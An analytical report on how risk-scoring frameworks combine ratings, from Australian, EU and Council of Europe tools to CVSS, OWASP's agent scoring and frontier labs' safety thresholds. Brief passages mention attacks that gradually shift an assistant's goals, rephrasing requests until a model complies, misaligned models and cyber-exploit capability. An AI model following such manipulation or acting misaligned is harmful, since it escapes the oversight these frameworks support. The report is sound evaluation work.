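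*Building trust in government AI*, from CSIRO, the national science agency that helped with the redesign, describes four layers of assessment. Under the first, some uses are high-risk by default, such as those where harm could be irreversible. The second uses pattern matching to find dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. The third is a safety net meant to catch high risks that the first two miss. The fourth classifies the system again using a cumulative score, and a mismatch with the earlier layers indicates that the case needs a closer look.

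The pattern layer addresses a gap in the maximum rule. A system may be fairly autonomous, run on an outside company's servers and have little human oversight. Each might be a medium risk, and the maximum rule would then rate the combination medium. Together they may be much worse, because an error can spread before anyone in the agency can notice it. A sum would count all three risks but treat any three medium risks alike, while a rule for this specific combination can rate it high.

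Unlike in Canada, the cumulative score here seems to serve as a check on the other layers, so a low total doesn't simply cancel a default high rating. CSIRO reports that the researchers tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases with a known risk level, and that it consistently identified high-risk ones. But its article gives no error rates, and the testers had helped to build the framework. The main drawback is that outsiders will find it harder to work out why a system got its rating than they would under a "highest of eight" rule.

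The result can be strict. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. It is high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people get. The agency then needs a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility measures, and the case goes to the AI Review Committee.

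### The same logic in Germany and at the Council of Europe

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, proposed its criticality pyramid in 2019. It sorts uses of algorithms into five levels according to the harm they could do, taking both likelihood and severity into account:

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
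| 2 | Some | Duties such as transparency, and checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval in advance |
| 4 | Serious | Further measures such as continuous oversight by the authorities |
| 5 | Untenable | A full or partial ban |

The pyramid is one of two frameworks in the comparison by Schmitz and colleagues that take the worst rating on any dimension. This rule suits a scale that ends in a ban, because excellent data security is no reason to allow a use that poses an untenable threat to people's rights. The rule works less well in the middle of the pyramid, where the rating determines how much supervision a system needs, because a system with several significant problems may well need more than a system with one.

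The other framework is the Alan Turing Institute's *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems*, which the British institute wrote for the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights. It calculates an index for each possible harm:

Risk index = gravity of the harm + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity and likelihood each run from 1 to 4. The number of people adds between 0.5 points (up to 10,000 people) and 2 points (more than a million). The highest index then determines the overall result.

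The proposal therefore adds the scores for gravity, likelihood and number of people affected within each harm, then takes the highest total as the system's overall rating. Within a single harm, low likelihood offsets high gravity point for point. An unlikely catastrophic harm to a few thousand people has an index of 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. A minor harm that is very likely to affect more than a million people has an index of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If a system poses both, the minor harm sets its overall rating. The maximum rule can't correct this, because it compares only the totals.

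The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (May 2022) named the institute's proposal as a possible basis for the Council's own method, which the Council later adopted in a different form. The outline begins with a threshold test, and a system needs no further assessment if the test doesn't identify it as likely to pose significant risks. Looking at the worst harm rather than an average makes sense in a method with such a test, because nobody will examine the system again if the test misses something.

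### One listed use is enough under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses legal classes instead of scores. It prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others, including chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone.

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second is when it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential public benefits. One listed use is enough, so recruitment software stays high-risk even if it is secure and well documented, or if most customers use it only to schedule interviews.

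Article 6(3) softens this for the uses in Annex III. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
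- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document why it applies.

The claims software is on the list because it helps a public authority evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The supplier might argue that it is exempt because selecting claims for an official to check is only a preparatory task. But the software uses personal data to predict which claimants have made faulty claims, which probably counts as profiling, so the exemption wouldn't apply.

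Unlike the other frameworks in this section, the Act gives Designs A and B the same class, because the class depends on the use and not on how well the system performs. Both designs therefore need thorough work on risk, data quality and human oversight, but the class does not help the agency choose which to buy. Safeguards do not lower the class either, though they matter for a separate test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

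The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Testing the rule

The simplest objection to the maximum rule is that it ignores almost everything an assessor finds out. A system rated 5 on one dimension and 1 on the other four gets the same overall rating as a system rated 5 on all five. A regulator who can inspect only one of them this month would surely choose the second, but can't tell from the overall ratings which one that is.

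Reducing one risk often leaves the overall rating unchanged. If the engineers lower Design A's privacy risk from 2 to 1, its overall rating stays at 5. Design B's five ratings are all 3, so every one of them has to fall before the overall rating does. A risk can also rise without changing the overall rating. Design A's supplier could stop encrypting the files and let the privacy risk rise from 2 to 5, and the overall rating would still be 5.

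The maximum rule doesn't eliminate trade-offs either. A version of Design A rated 4 on every dimension would get an overall 4 and beat the original, even though it would be only one point better on fairness and two points worse on each of the other four dimensions. One point off the worst rating therefore outweighs eight points added elsewhere. An agency that adopts this rule has also chosen an exchange rate, one far more extreme than most people would defend if they saw it written down.

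Adding a dimension can raise the overall rating but never lower it. This fixes a flaw in averaging, where an extra dimension rated 1 brought Design A below the limit for approval. But longer lists also tend to produce higher ratings. Suppose each dimension has a 10 percent chance of a high rating, independently of the others. A system then has a 41 percent chance of a high overall rating with five dimensions, 57 percent with eight and 72 percent with twelve. Counts of high-risk systems therefore aren't comparable between frameworks with different numbers of dimensions.

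Mistakes in individual categories tend to push the overall rating up. If a use is truly low-risk in all eight Australian categories, and an assessor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rating each one medium, the chance of at least one such mistake is 34 percent. If two assessors work independently and always adopt the higher rating, the chance rises to 56 percent. Real assessors' errors are probably not independent, which would make the effect smaller but not reverse it.

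The rule also gives people a reason to push for lowering the highest rating. A manager who wants Design A approved can ignore the other four ratings and argue that its unfairness is a 3, not a 5. If the argument succeeds, the overall rating falls from 5 to 3, while the average would fall only from 2.6 to 2.2. The Australian instruction to choose the higher rating in a disagreement helps if someone on the team is willing to disagree with the manager.

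### Comparing the next-worst rating

Assessors can fix several of these defects by ordering each system's ratings from worst to best and comparing the worst ratings first. If those are equal, they compare the next-worst, and so on until they find a difference. Economists call this rule leximin, and Amartya Sen described it in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) as a way to compare societies by their worst-off members.

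| Comparison | Maximum rule | With the next-worst as a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 against 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Tie | One bad rating is better than five |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 against 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | Tie | The improvement counts |
| 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 against 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Design B | Design B |

Every improvement now counts for something, and the comparison still needs only ordinal levels and no weights. The tie-breaker also handles extra dimensions better. If Designs A and B both get a 5 for environmental damage, they tie under the maximum rule because both have an overall 5. With the tie-breaker, the two environmental ratings cancel out and Design B still wins.

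The repaired rule keeps the extreme exchange rate, so a system with a 5 and four 1s still loses to a system with a 4 on everything. Assessors can see how extreme this is by replacing each rating r with 6ʳ and adding the results. With five dimensions, this sum ranks systems in the same order as the repaired rule, because five ratings at one level (5 × 6ʳ) add up to less than a single rating at the next level up (6 × 6ʳ). With 2ʳ instead, a single 5 counts as much as two 4s or four 3s. Design A's sum is then 48 and Design B's is 40, so Design B still wins, but several middling risks can now outweigh one severe risk. An agency that finds the average too lenient and the maximum too harsh could choose a base between 1 and 6, but it would then have to defend its choice, and the maximum rule was supposed to avoid that kind of argument.

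The repair also produces a ranking rather than a level. A ranking helps people choose between two designs or decide which system to inspect first. It doesn't help them decide whether a single system needs a full assessment, which is the decision the Australian tool supports.

### What the rule is good for

The strongest reason to use the maximum rule is that it never hides a severe rating. An official who sees an overall "low" knows that every dimension was rated low, whereas an average of 1.8 can include a 5. Anyone can also check the result without a calculator and see which dimension produced it.

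This matters most when the rating decides which systems get a closer look. If the rule sends a harmless system to a full assessment, the agency loses some staff time, but an average that wrongly lets Design A through harms claimants with foreign-sounding names, perhaps for years before anyone notices. Still, at the error rate above, about 34 of every 100 harmless uses would go on to a full assessment. If each assessment took 40 hours, like the old one in New South Wales, the total would be 1,360 hours. CSIRO lists overstretched experts among the problems with the original framework there, and reviewers who spend time on false alarms have less time for systems like Design A.

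Avoiding weights is a smaller advantage than it seems. No committee has to choose between 0.30 and 0.35 for fairness, but someone still had to decide what "major" means in each of the Australian guidance's eight categories. For discrimination, it means major, tangible harm to individuals and several communities. For public confidence, it includes high-profile negative stories that both government and opposition see as a significant failure of management. At the same likelihood, the two lead to the same overall rating, so a system that embarrasses the government can receive as much oversight as one that harms people through discrimination. The guidance does publish its definitions, so a claimants' group that objects to this equivalence can point to the exact lines it wants the government to change.

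## Multiplying scores

Multiplying scores makes sense when each factor scales the effect of the others. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance each year of getting into the welfare agency's network and, once inside, a 50 percent chance of reaching the claims database, which holds files on 20,000 people. The expected number of people exposed each year is 0.10 × 0.50 × 20,000 = 1,000. Halving any of the three figures halves the result, and if any of them is zero, the risk is zero.

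Unfairness and poor privacy don't scale each other like this. Encrypting the files doesn't help a claimant whom the software flags because of his name. If the agency multiplies its five ratings anyway, Design A scores 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 and Design B scores 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, so the design with the severe unfairness appears to have a third of the other's risk. As in NVIDIA's formula, halving one rating offsets doubling another.

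Multiplication is easier to defend among the factors behind a single risk, and security specialists have long used it there.

### The severity score for ordinary software

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and anything lower is low. An analyst answers questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much an attacker could damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

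In version 3, the equation turns each answer into a number and multiplies the numbers for ease of attack. An attack over the internet counts as 0.85, and one that requires touching the machine counts as 0.2. In the simpler of its two forms, the equation then adds a figure for impact. A flaw that gives a stranger on the internet complete control, without a password or any help from a user, scores 9.8. The same flaw scores 6.8 if the attacker has to touch the machine. Because impact is added, a flaw with total impact still scores about 6 when the attack is as difficult as the scale allows.

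The full equation includes a term raised to the 15th power, and the specification doesn't explain the constants. The NIST report *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the scores match the judgement of the people who maintain CVSS. Twelve of these experts compared 66 types of vulnerability in pairs and said which was worse and whether it was much worse. The 66 types cover 90 percent of the scored entries in the US national database.

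The researchers merged the twelve rankings by a voting procedure and looked for scores that fit the merged ranking and were as close as possible to the official ones. The average gap was 0.13 points. A second set of scores, chosen to keep the largest gap small, reduced it to 0.40 points. Of the 66 types, 65 were in the right severity band.

This shows that the equation reproduces the opinion of a particular group, as its designers intended, but the test didn't compare the scores with actual damage. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5 percent of the pairs, and for 14.4 percent they ranked the two flaws in opposite order.

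Mell and colleagues agree with critics that arithmetic on ordinal answers is usually invalid. They accept it here as long as people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities.

### OWASP's system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) said version 1.0 would follow in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

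The system assumes that an agent's abilities act as a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. A flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor without human approval.

An assessor calculates the score in five steps:

1. Rate the flaw with CVSS version 4.0, which separates damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems connected to it.
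2. Score the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and add the results. The factors are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification.
3. Choose a threat multiplier: 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, or 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The default is 0.97.
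4. Calculate the uplift: (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier.
5. Calculate the final score: (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Three cases with the default threat multiplier show how the parts interact:

| CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | Mitigation factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
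| 8.0 | 7 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 1.36 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| 4.0 | 10 | 6 × 1.0 × 0.97 = 5.82 | 1.00 | 9.8 |
| 8.0 | 7 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 1.36 | 0.67 | 6.3 |

The flaw in the second case ranks above the first, though its technical severity is half as high. OWASP intends such reversals and tells organisations to fix flaws in order of final score. But a force multiplier should add the most to the most severe flaws. In this formula, the uplift is a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10, so the mildest flaws gain the most. With a factor sum of 10, a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 ends up at 9.7, which is critical, whereas it would end up at 0.2 if the agent's abilities doubled the severity of every flaw.

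The design does keep every score within the scale. Raising 8.0 by 70 percent would give 13.6, so OWASP would need a cap, which would give many serious flaws the same score.

The same feature affects OWASP's advice on repairs. In one of its examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the factor sum is 6.5 and the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that the operator should restrict the agent, because a patch alone won't reduce the score much. This may well be good advice, but the score is weak evidence for it, because a flaw with a CVSS score of zero would still get 6.3 on the same agent.

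### What strong safeguards do to the score

In the third case, the final score of 6.3 is below the CVSS score of 8.0, which OWASP describes as the floor for the risk. This happens because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total. If it multiplied only the uplift, the result would be 8.0 + 0.67 × 1.36 = 8.9, which is above the floor.

No flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, so none can be high or critical. With partial safeguards, the limit is 8.3, so none can be critical. Like the deduction in Canada's tool, the discount applies to the whole score, whichever part of the risk the safeguards address. However, OWASP's standard for "strong" is demanding, since safeguards must be validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. By default, OWASP assumes there are no safeguards worth counting.

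OWASP says that 0.67 is a provisional value the designers agreed on, and it plans to adjust the value when organisations report how well their safeguards work. Raising the factor to 0.75 would be enough to bring the third case's score to 7.0 and change its rating from medium to high.

### Ten factors that offset one another

The ten factors have equal weights, so within their sum a half-point increase in one offsets a half-point decrease in any other. Suppose one agent can act in production systems without approval, use powerful tools, take on other identities and rewrite its own code. A second agent can only read data, and a human approves every action, but it follows plain-language instructions, behaves unpredictably, leaves no usable record of its reasoning and remembers past sessions. If each agent gets the maximum score on its four factors and zero on the other six, a flaw with a CVSS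 score of 6.0 scores 7.6 in both.

Multiplication would fit better than a sum here. An agent with complete autonomy but no tools can't do much, and neither can one that has powerful tools but needs approval each time it uses them. Multiplying autonomy by tools would capture this, because a zero for either would remove that part of the uplift. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each type of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use it.

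The scoring also counts some of the agent's reach twice. When assessors rate damage to connected systems in CVSS, OWASP tells them to include every system the agent can reach through its tools or through other agents. The agent then gets further points for tools and for interaction with other agents. In the tool misuse example, access to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and both of these factors.

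### How far anyone can trust the ranking

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so users should not average them across findings and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical. The warning is sensible, and it also applies to the factor values used to calculate the scores, which are ordinal too. A partial factor counts as 0.5, so an agent with four partial factors has a sum of 2.0 and ranks above an agent with one full and one partial factor, whose sum is 1.5. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.25, the sums would be 1.0 and 1.25, and the order would reverse.

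The formula also goes beyond the use of CVSS scores that Mell and colleagues defended. It subtracts the score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which treats the score as a quantity and not just a position in a ranking. Moreover, their test covered CVSS version 3, whereas AIVSS requires version 4.0.

OWASP gives one worked example for each of ten risk categories. The examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and final scores from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven of the ten are critical, compared with three under CVSS, and an organisation that follows the advice about bands has to treat all seven as equally urgent. Apart from a tie at the top, only two neighbouring examples change places in the CVSS order, although OWASP expects the uplift to reshuffle it significantly.

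In December 2025, OWASP also asked its contributors to rank the ten categories by severity. They put access control first, followed closely by attacks on critical systems and manipulation of goals. In the worked examples, manipulation of goals has the lowest score and attacks on critical systems come seventh. If categories that OWASP describes as similarly ranked count as ties, the correlation between the two rankings is close to zero. The comparison is rough because the contributors ranked whole categories, while each worked score describes a single invented attack. Still, the survey doesn't validate these scores, although OWASP calls it an external validation signal.

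A test like NIST's, in which experts compare pairs of concrete cases, would be a better check. OWASP is also developing a decision tree to turn its severity bands into actions. The tree could account for an organisation's situation without more arithmetic on the scores.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and for five numbers it is the fifth root. As with a product, doubling one number offsets halving another, but the result is on the same scale as the original numbers. The geometric mean equals the ordinary average when all the numbers are the same and is lower when they differ.

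Whether this penalises an unbalanced system depends on what the numbers measure. If they are risk ratings, a lower result is better, so an uneven set of ratings gets a bonus. If they are safety ratings, a lower result is worse and unevenness costs points. The two designs show the difference, with safety calculated first as 6 minus the risk rating and then as 5 minus the risk rating:

| Calculation | Design A | Design B | Which looks safer |
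|---|---|---|---|
| Average of risk ratings | 2.60 | 3.00 | A |
| Geometric mean of risk ratings | 2.40 | 3.00 | A, by more |
| Average of safety ratings from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.00 | A |
| Geometric mean of safety ratings from 1 to 5 | 3.03 | 3.00 | A, barely |
| Geometric mean of safety ratings from 0 to 4 | 0 | 2.00 | B |

Reversing the scale almost eliminates Design A's lead. Whether Design A loses depends on where the scale starts. If the worst fairness rating is worth 1, four good ratings can still make up for it, but if it is worth 0, no other ratings can. An arithmetic mean avoids this problem because moving the zero changes both designs' scores by the same amount. Anyone who uses a geometric mean therefore has to decide which level of performance scores zero, and so which failures good ratings elsewhere can't make up for.

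### Safety and capability on a public dashboard

In September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* presented a dashboard that combines a model's safety score s and its capability c by the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. This is a geometric mean with a weight w that users set.

With w = 0.5 and s = 80, a model with c = 40 scores √(80 × 60) = 69. If c rises to 70 and its behaviour stays the same, it scores √(80 × 30) = 49, and perfect behaviour would raise this only to 55. The trade-off rate between capability and safety also changes as c rises. At w = 0.5, one more point of capability lowers the score about as much as losing s / (100 − c) points of safety, which is 1.3 points when c is 40 and 2.7 when c is 70. In a weighted sum, the rate would stay the same.

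Including capability is reasonable because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But if capability scales the effect of bad behaviour, the natural product is the tendency to misbehave times capability, or (100 − s) × c. The dashboard instead multiplies the two good qualities. Under the first product, a model that never misbehaves poses no risk however capable it is, and neither does a model that can't do anything. On the dashboard at w = 0.5, a perfectly behaved model with c = 70 gets 55, and a badly behaved model with no capability (s = 0, c = 0) gets the worst possible score. Some caution about capable models is reasonable, because no set of tests can establish that a model never misbehaves, but giving the worst score to a model that can't do anything is harder to justify.

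### Results for 18 models

The safety scores come from 1,188 test items in 19 public benchmarks. They cover four kinds of risk from the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The researchers tested each item in its published form, in several rephrased versions and inside an invented workplace scenario. They left the published form out of the final scores because models may have been trained on it.

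Switching from the average over the altered versions to worst-case scoring, which keeps only the lowest result for each item, lowers the scores of all 18 models by about 15 to 37 points. These are six of them, without any adjustment for capability:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
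| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Gemma and Llama 3.1 have the same average, but Llama is much more likely to fail at least one version of a request. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep rephrasing a request until it complies, so the worst-case figure is more informative for assessing misuse.

The worst-case view is also more sensitive to mistakes in the tests. A human rater compared a sample of altered items with the originals and found that 83 percent still tested the same harm, but only 67 percent of those on manipulation did. If a faulty version produces the lowest score, the worst-case result depends on that score alone. Adding more versions is also likely to lower the worst result, even if the model hasn't changed.

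### Averages under the geometric mean

The geometric mean applies only when the user includes capability. Before capability is added, the published overall scores match a simple average of the four risk categories, even in the worst-case view. A point gained on weapons can therefore offset a point lost on manipulation.

Multiplying scores instead of averaging them can change which company ranks higher. In the worst-case view, xAI's models score 65.4 on weapons, 71.2 on cyber attacks, 60.2 on loss of control and 41.4 on manipulation. Models from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, score 62.8, 61.1, 65.0 and 48.1 in the same categories. The plain average puts xAI ahead by 59.6 to 59.3. A geometric mean would put Z.ai ahead by 58.9 to 58.4, because its scores are more even.

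Within the weapons category, the offsetting can be much larger. Google's models score 97.2 on a benchmark of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but only 24.6 on one that measures whether the answers would be useful to an attacker in practice. The arithmetic mean is 60.9, while a geometric mean would be about 49. Mistral's models score 18.8 and 0.0 on the same two benchmarks, so a geometric mean would give them zero for the whole category, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one failed benchmark with a limited set of prompts.

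As in the VCIO model, grouping the benchmarks by risk also gives them different weights. The loss of control score depends on one set of multiple-choice questions, while the manipulation score depends on eleven benchmarks. One point on the multiple-choice questions therefore counts as much in the overall score as eleven points on any one manipulation benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong to which risk.

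Unlike these weights, the capability weight is visible to users, who can adjust it with a slider and watch the ranking change. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 16 said they understood how changing the capability weight affects the ranking, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent. These answers are self-reported, so actual understanding may be lower. The slider also lets a company quote the score at whichever setting suits its model, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell how much of it comes from safety.

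## Separate thresholds for each kind of risk

An assessor can also set a separate threshold for each dimension instead of combining the ratings. A system then passes only if every rating is below its threshold. If the welfare agency rejects any design rated 4 or more on any dimension, Design A fails because it is rated 5 for fairness, and Design B passes because its five ratings are all 3.

The maximum rule with a limit of 4 gives the same results, since the worst rating is below 4 exactly when all of them are. But separate thresholds let the agency set a stricter limit for fairness than for transparency. The two scales need not be comparable, because nobody compares a fairness rating with a transparency rating. The agency can also attach a different duty to each threshold, such as encryption for a high privacy risk and a second official for a high fairness risk. Encryption then does not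 help a design meet the fairness threshold.

A design that is one point over a threshold fails, however low its other ratings are. Extra risk that stays within the thresholds doesn't affect the result. The supplier of a design rated 1 on everything could let all five ratings rise to 3 to save money, and the design would still pass. The thresholds also don't rank the designs that pass. If the agency starts rejecting fairness ratings of 3 as well, Design B also fails and the agency has no design left to buy.

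### From a capability to a safeguard

Companies that develop frontier models set separate thresholds for each kind of risk in their safety frameworks, and they mostly define these risks by dangerous capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each catastrophe from a hazard through an event to its consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model that can help build them, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A company can test for the hazard before anyone is harmed, although the same capability may also help medical research.

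*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, describes how such thresholds should work. A company first states its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm that it accepts. It then pairs a measure of the risk with a measure of the safeguards. If the risk measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own threshold, or the company pauses development or deployment. For example, if a company accepts a 0.1 percent chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and it estimates the chance at 5 percent without safeguards, its safeguards must cut the risk by 98 percent.

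### OpenAI's two levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, each with two levels:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
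| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model at Critical needs them during development as well, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

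The requirements at High differ by category. Self-improvement triggers only security controls. The biological and chemical category adds safeguards against misuse. Cybersecurity requires both, plus protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, finds this structure more sensible than the previous version's. But it objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers protection against misalignment, and that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

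Good results on biology can't offset a cyber finding, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders judges the safeguards and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks, and divided its work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story.

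OpenAI also uses a non-compensatory rule to choose its risk categories. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk that fails any one of these criteria gets no threshold, however severe it is. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that is 5,000 people and $500 billion, one death or grave injury is equivalent to $100 million in damage under this definition, so OpenAI has compared lives with money even though its framework contains no formula for doing so.

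OpenAI removed the threshold for persuasion in 2025 because it concluded that persuasion doesn't fit this definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. With separate thresholds, dropping the category means that a model can become arbitrarily persuasive without triggering any duty under the framework.

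In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice and a Californian law. The new framework also covers cyber risks, weapons and loss of control, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

### How the overall level disappeared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI planned to score models before and after safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. The framework's requirements applied as soon as the risk level rose in any one category, because capabilities in different fields don't necessarily improve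 at the same rate.

In practice, this was the maximum rule. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 gave the model an overall rating of medium, with persuasion and weapons at medium and the other two categories at low. Version 2 has no overall level. It also drops the terms "low" and "medium", because OpenAI found that it didn't use them in carrying out its preparedness work.

Removing the overall level lost little of practical value, since no one could tell from a "medium" rating whether to improve the cyber safeguards or the biological ones. The loss of the lower levels matters more to outsiders. The 2023 scorecard would have shown a model's rise from low to medium on cyber capability, whereas under version 2 the model is below High both before and after the change.

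OpenAI also lowered its threshold for Critical cyber capability. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit flaws of all severity levels "across all software projects", while Version 2 requires this only in many well-protected critical systems.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar structure. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above the thresholds and the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this edition with version 3.0 of the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026).

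Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own obligations include a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which can go to external reviewers. These reports quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). The policy therefore relies more on analysis and disclosure than its predecessor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of Anthropic's board, can request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

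The policy still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, and both changed in the spring of 2026. The research threshold concerned AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified that it means doubling the overall rate of advance in AI capabilities. The two readings can lead to different verdicts because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat.

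The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. A model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risk is acceptable, which the company's own governance bodies review before release.

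All three companies set separate thresholds for risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and AI research, and don't let a result in one area offset a result in another. They differ more in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework explicitly calls for a halt, Google DeepMind relies on an argument that its own internal bodies accept, and Anthropic now relies heavily on published reports.

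### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first applied its highest level, Critical, in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

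The evidence included automated and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent vulnerabilities, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In the expert-led tests, Astra also took over a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

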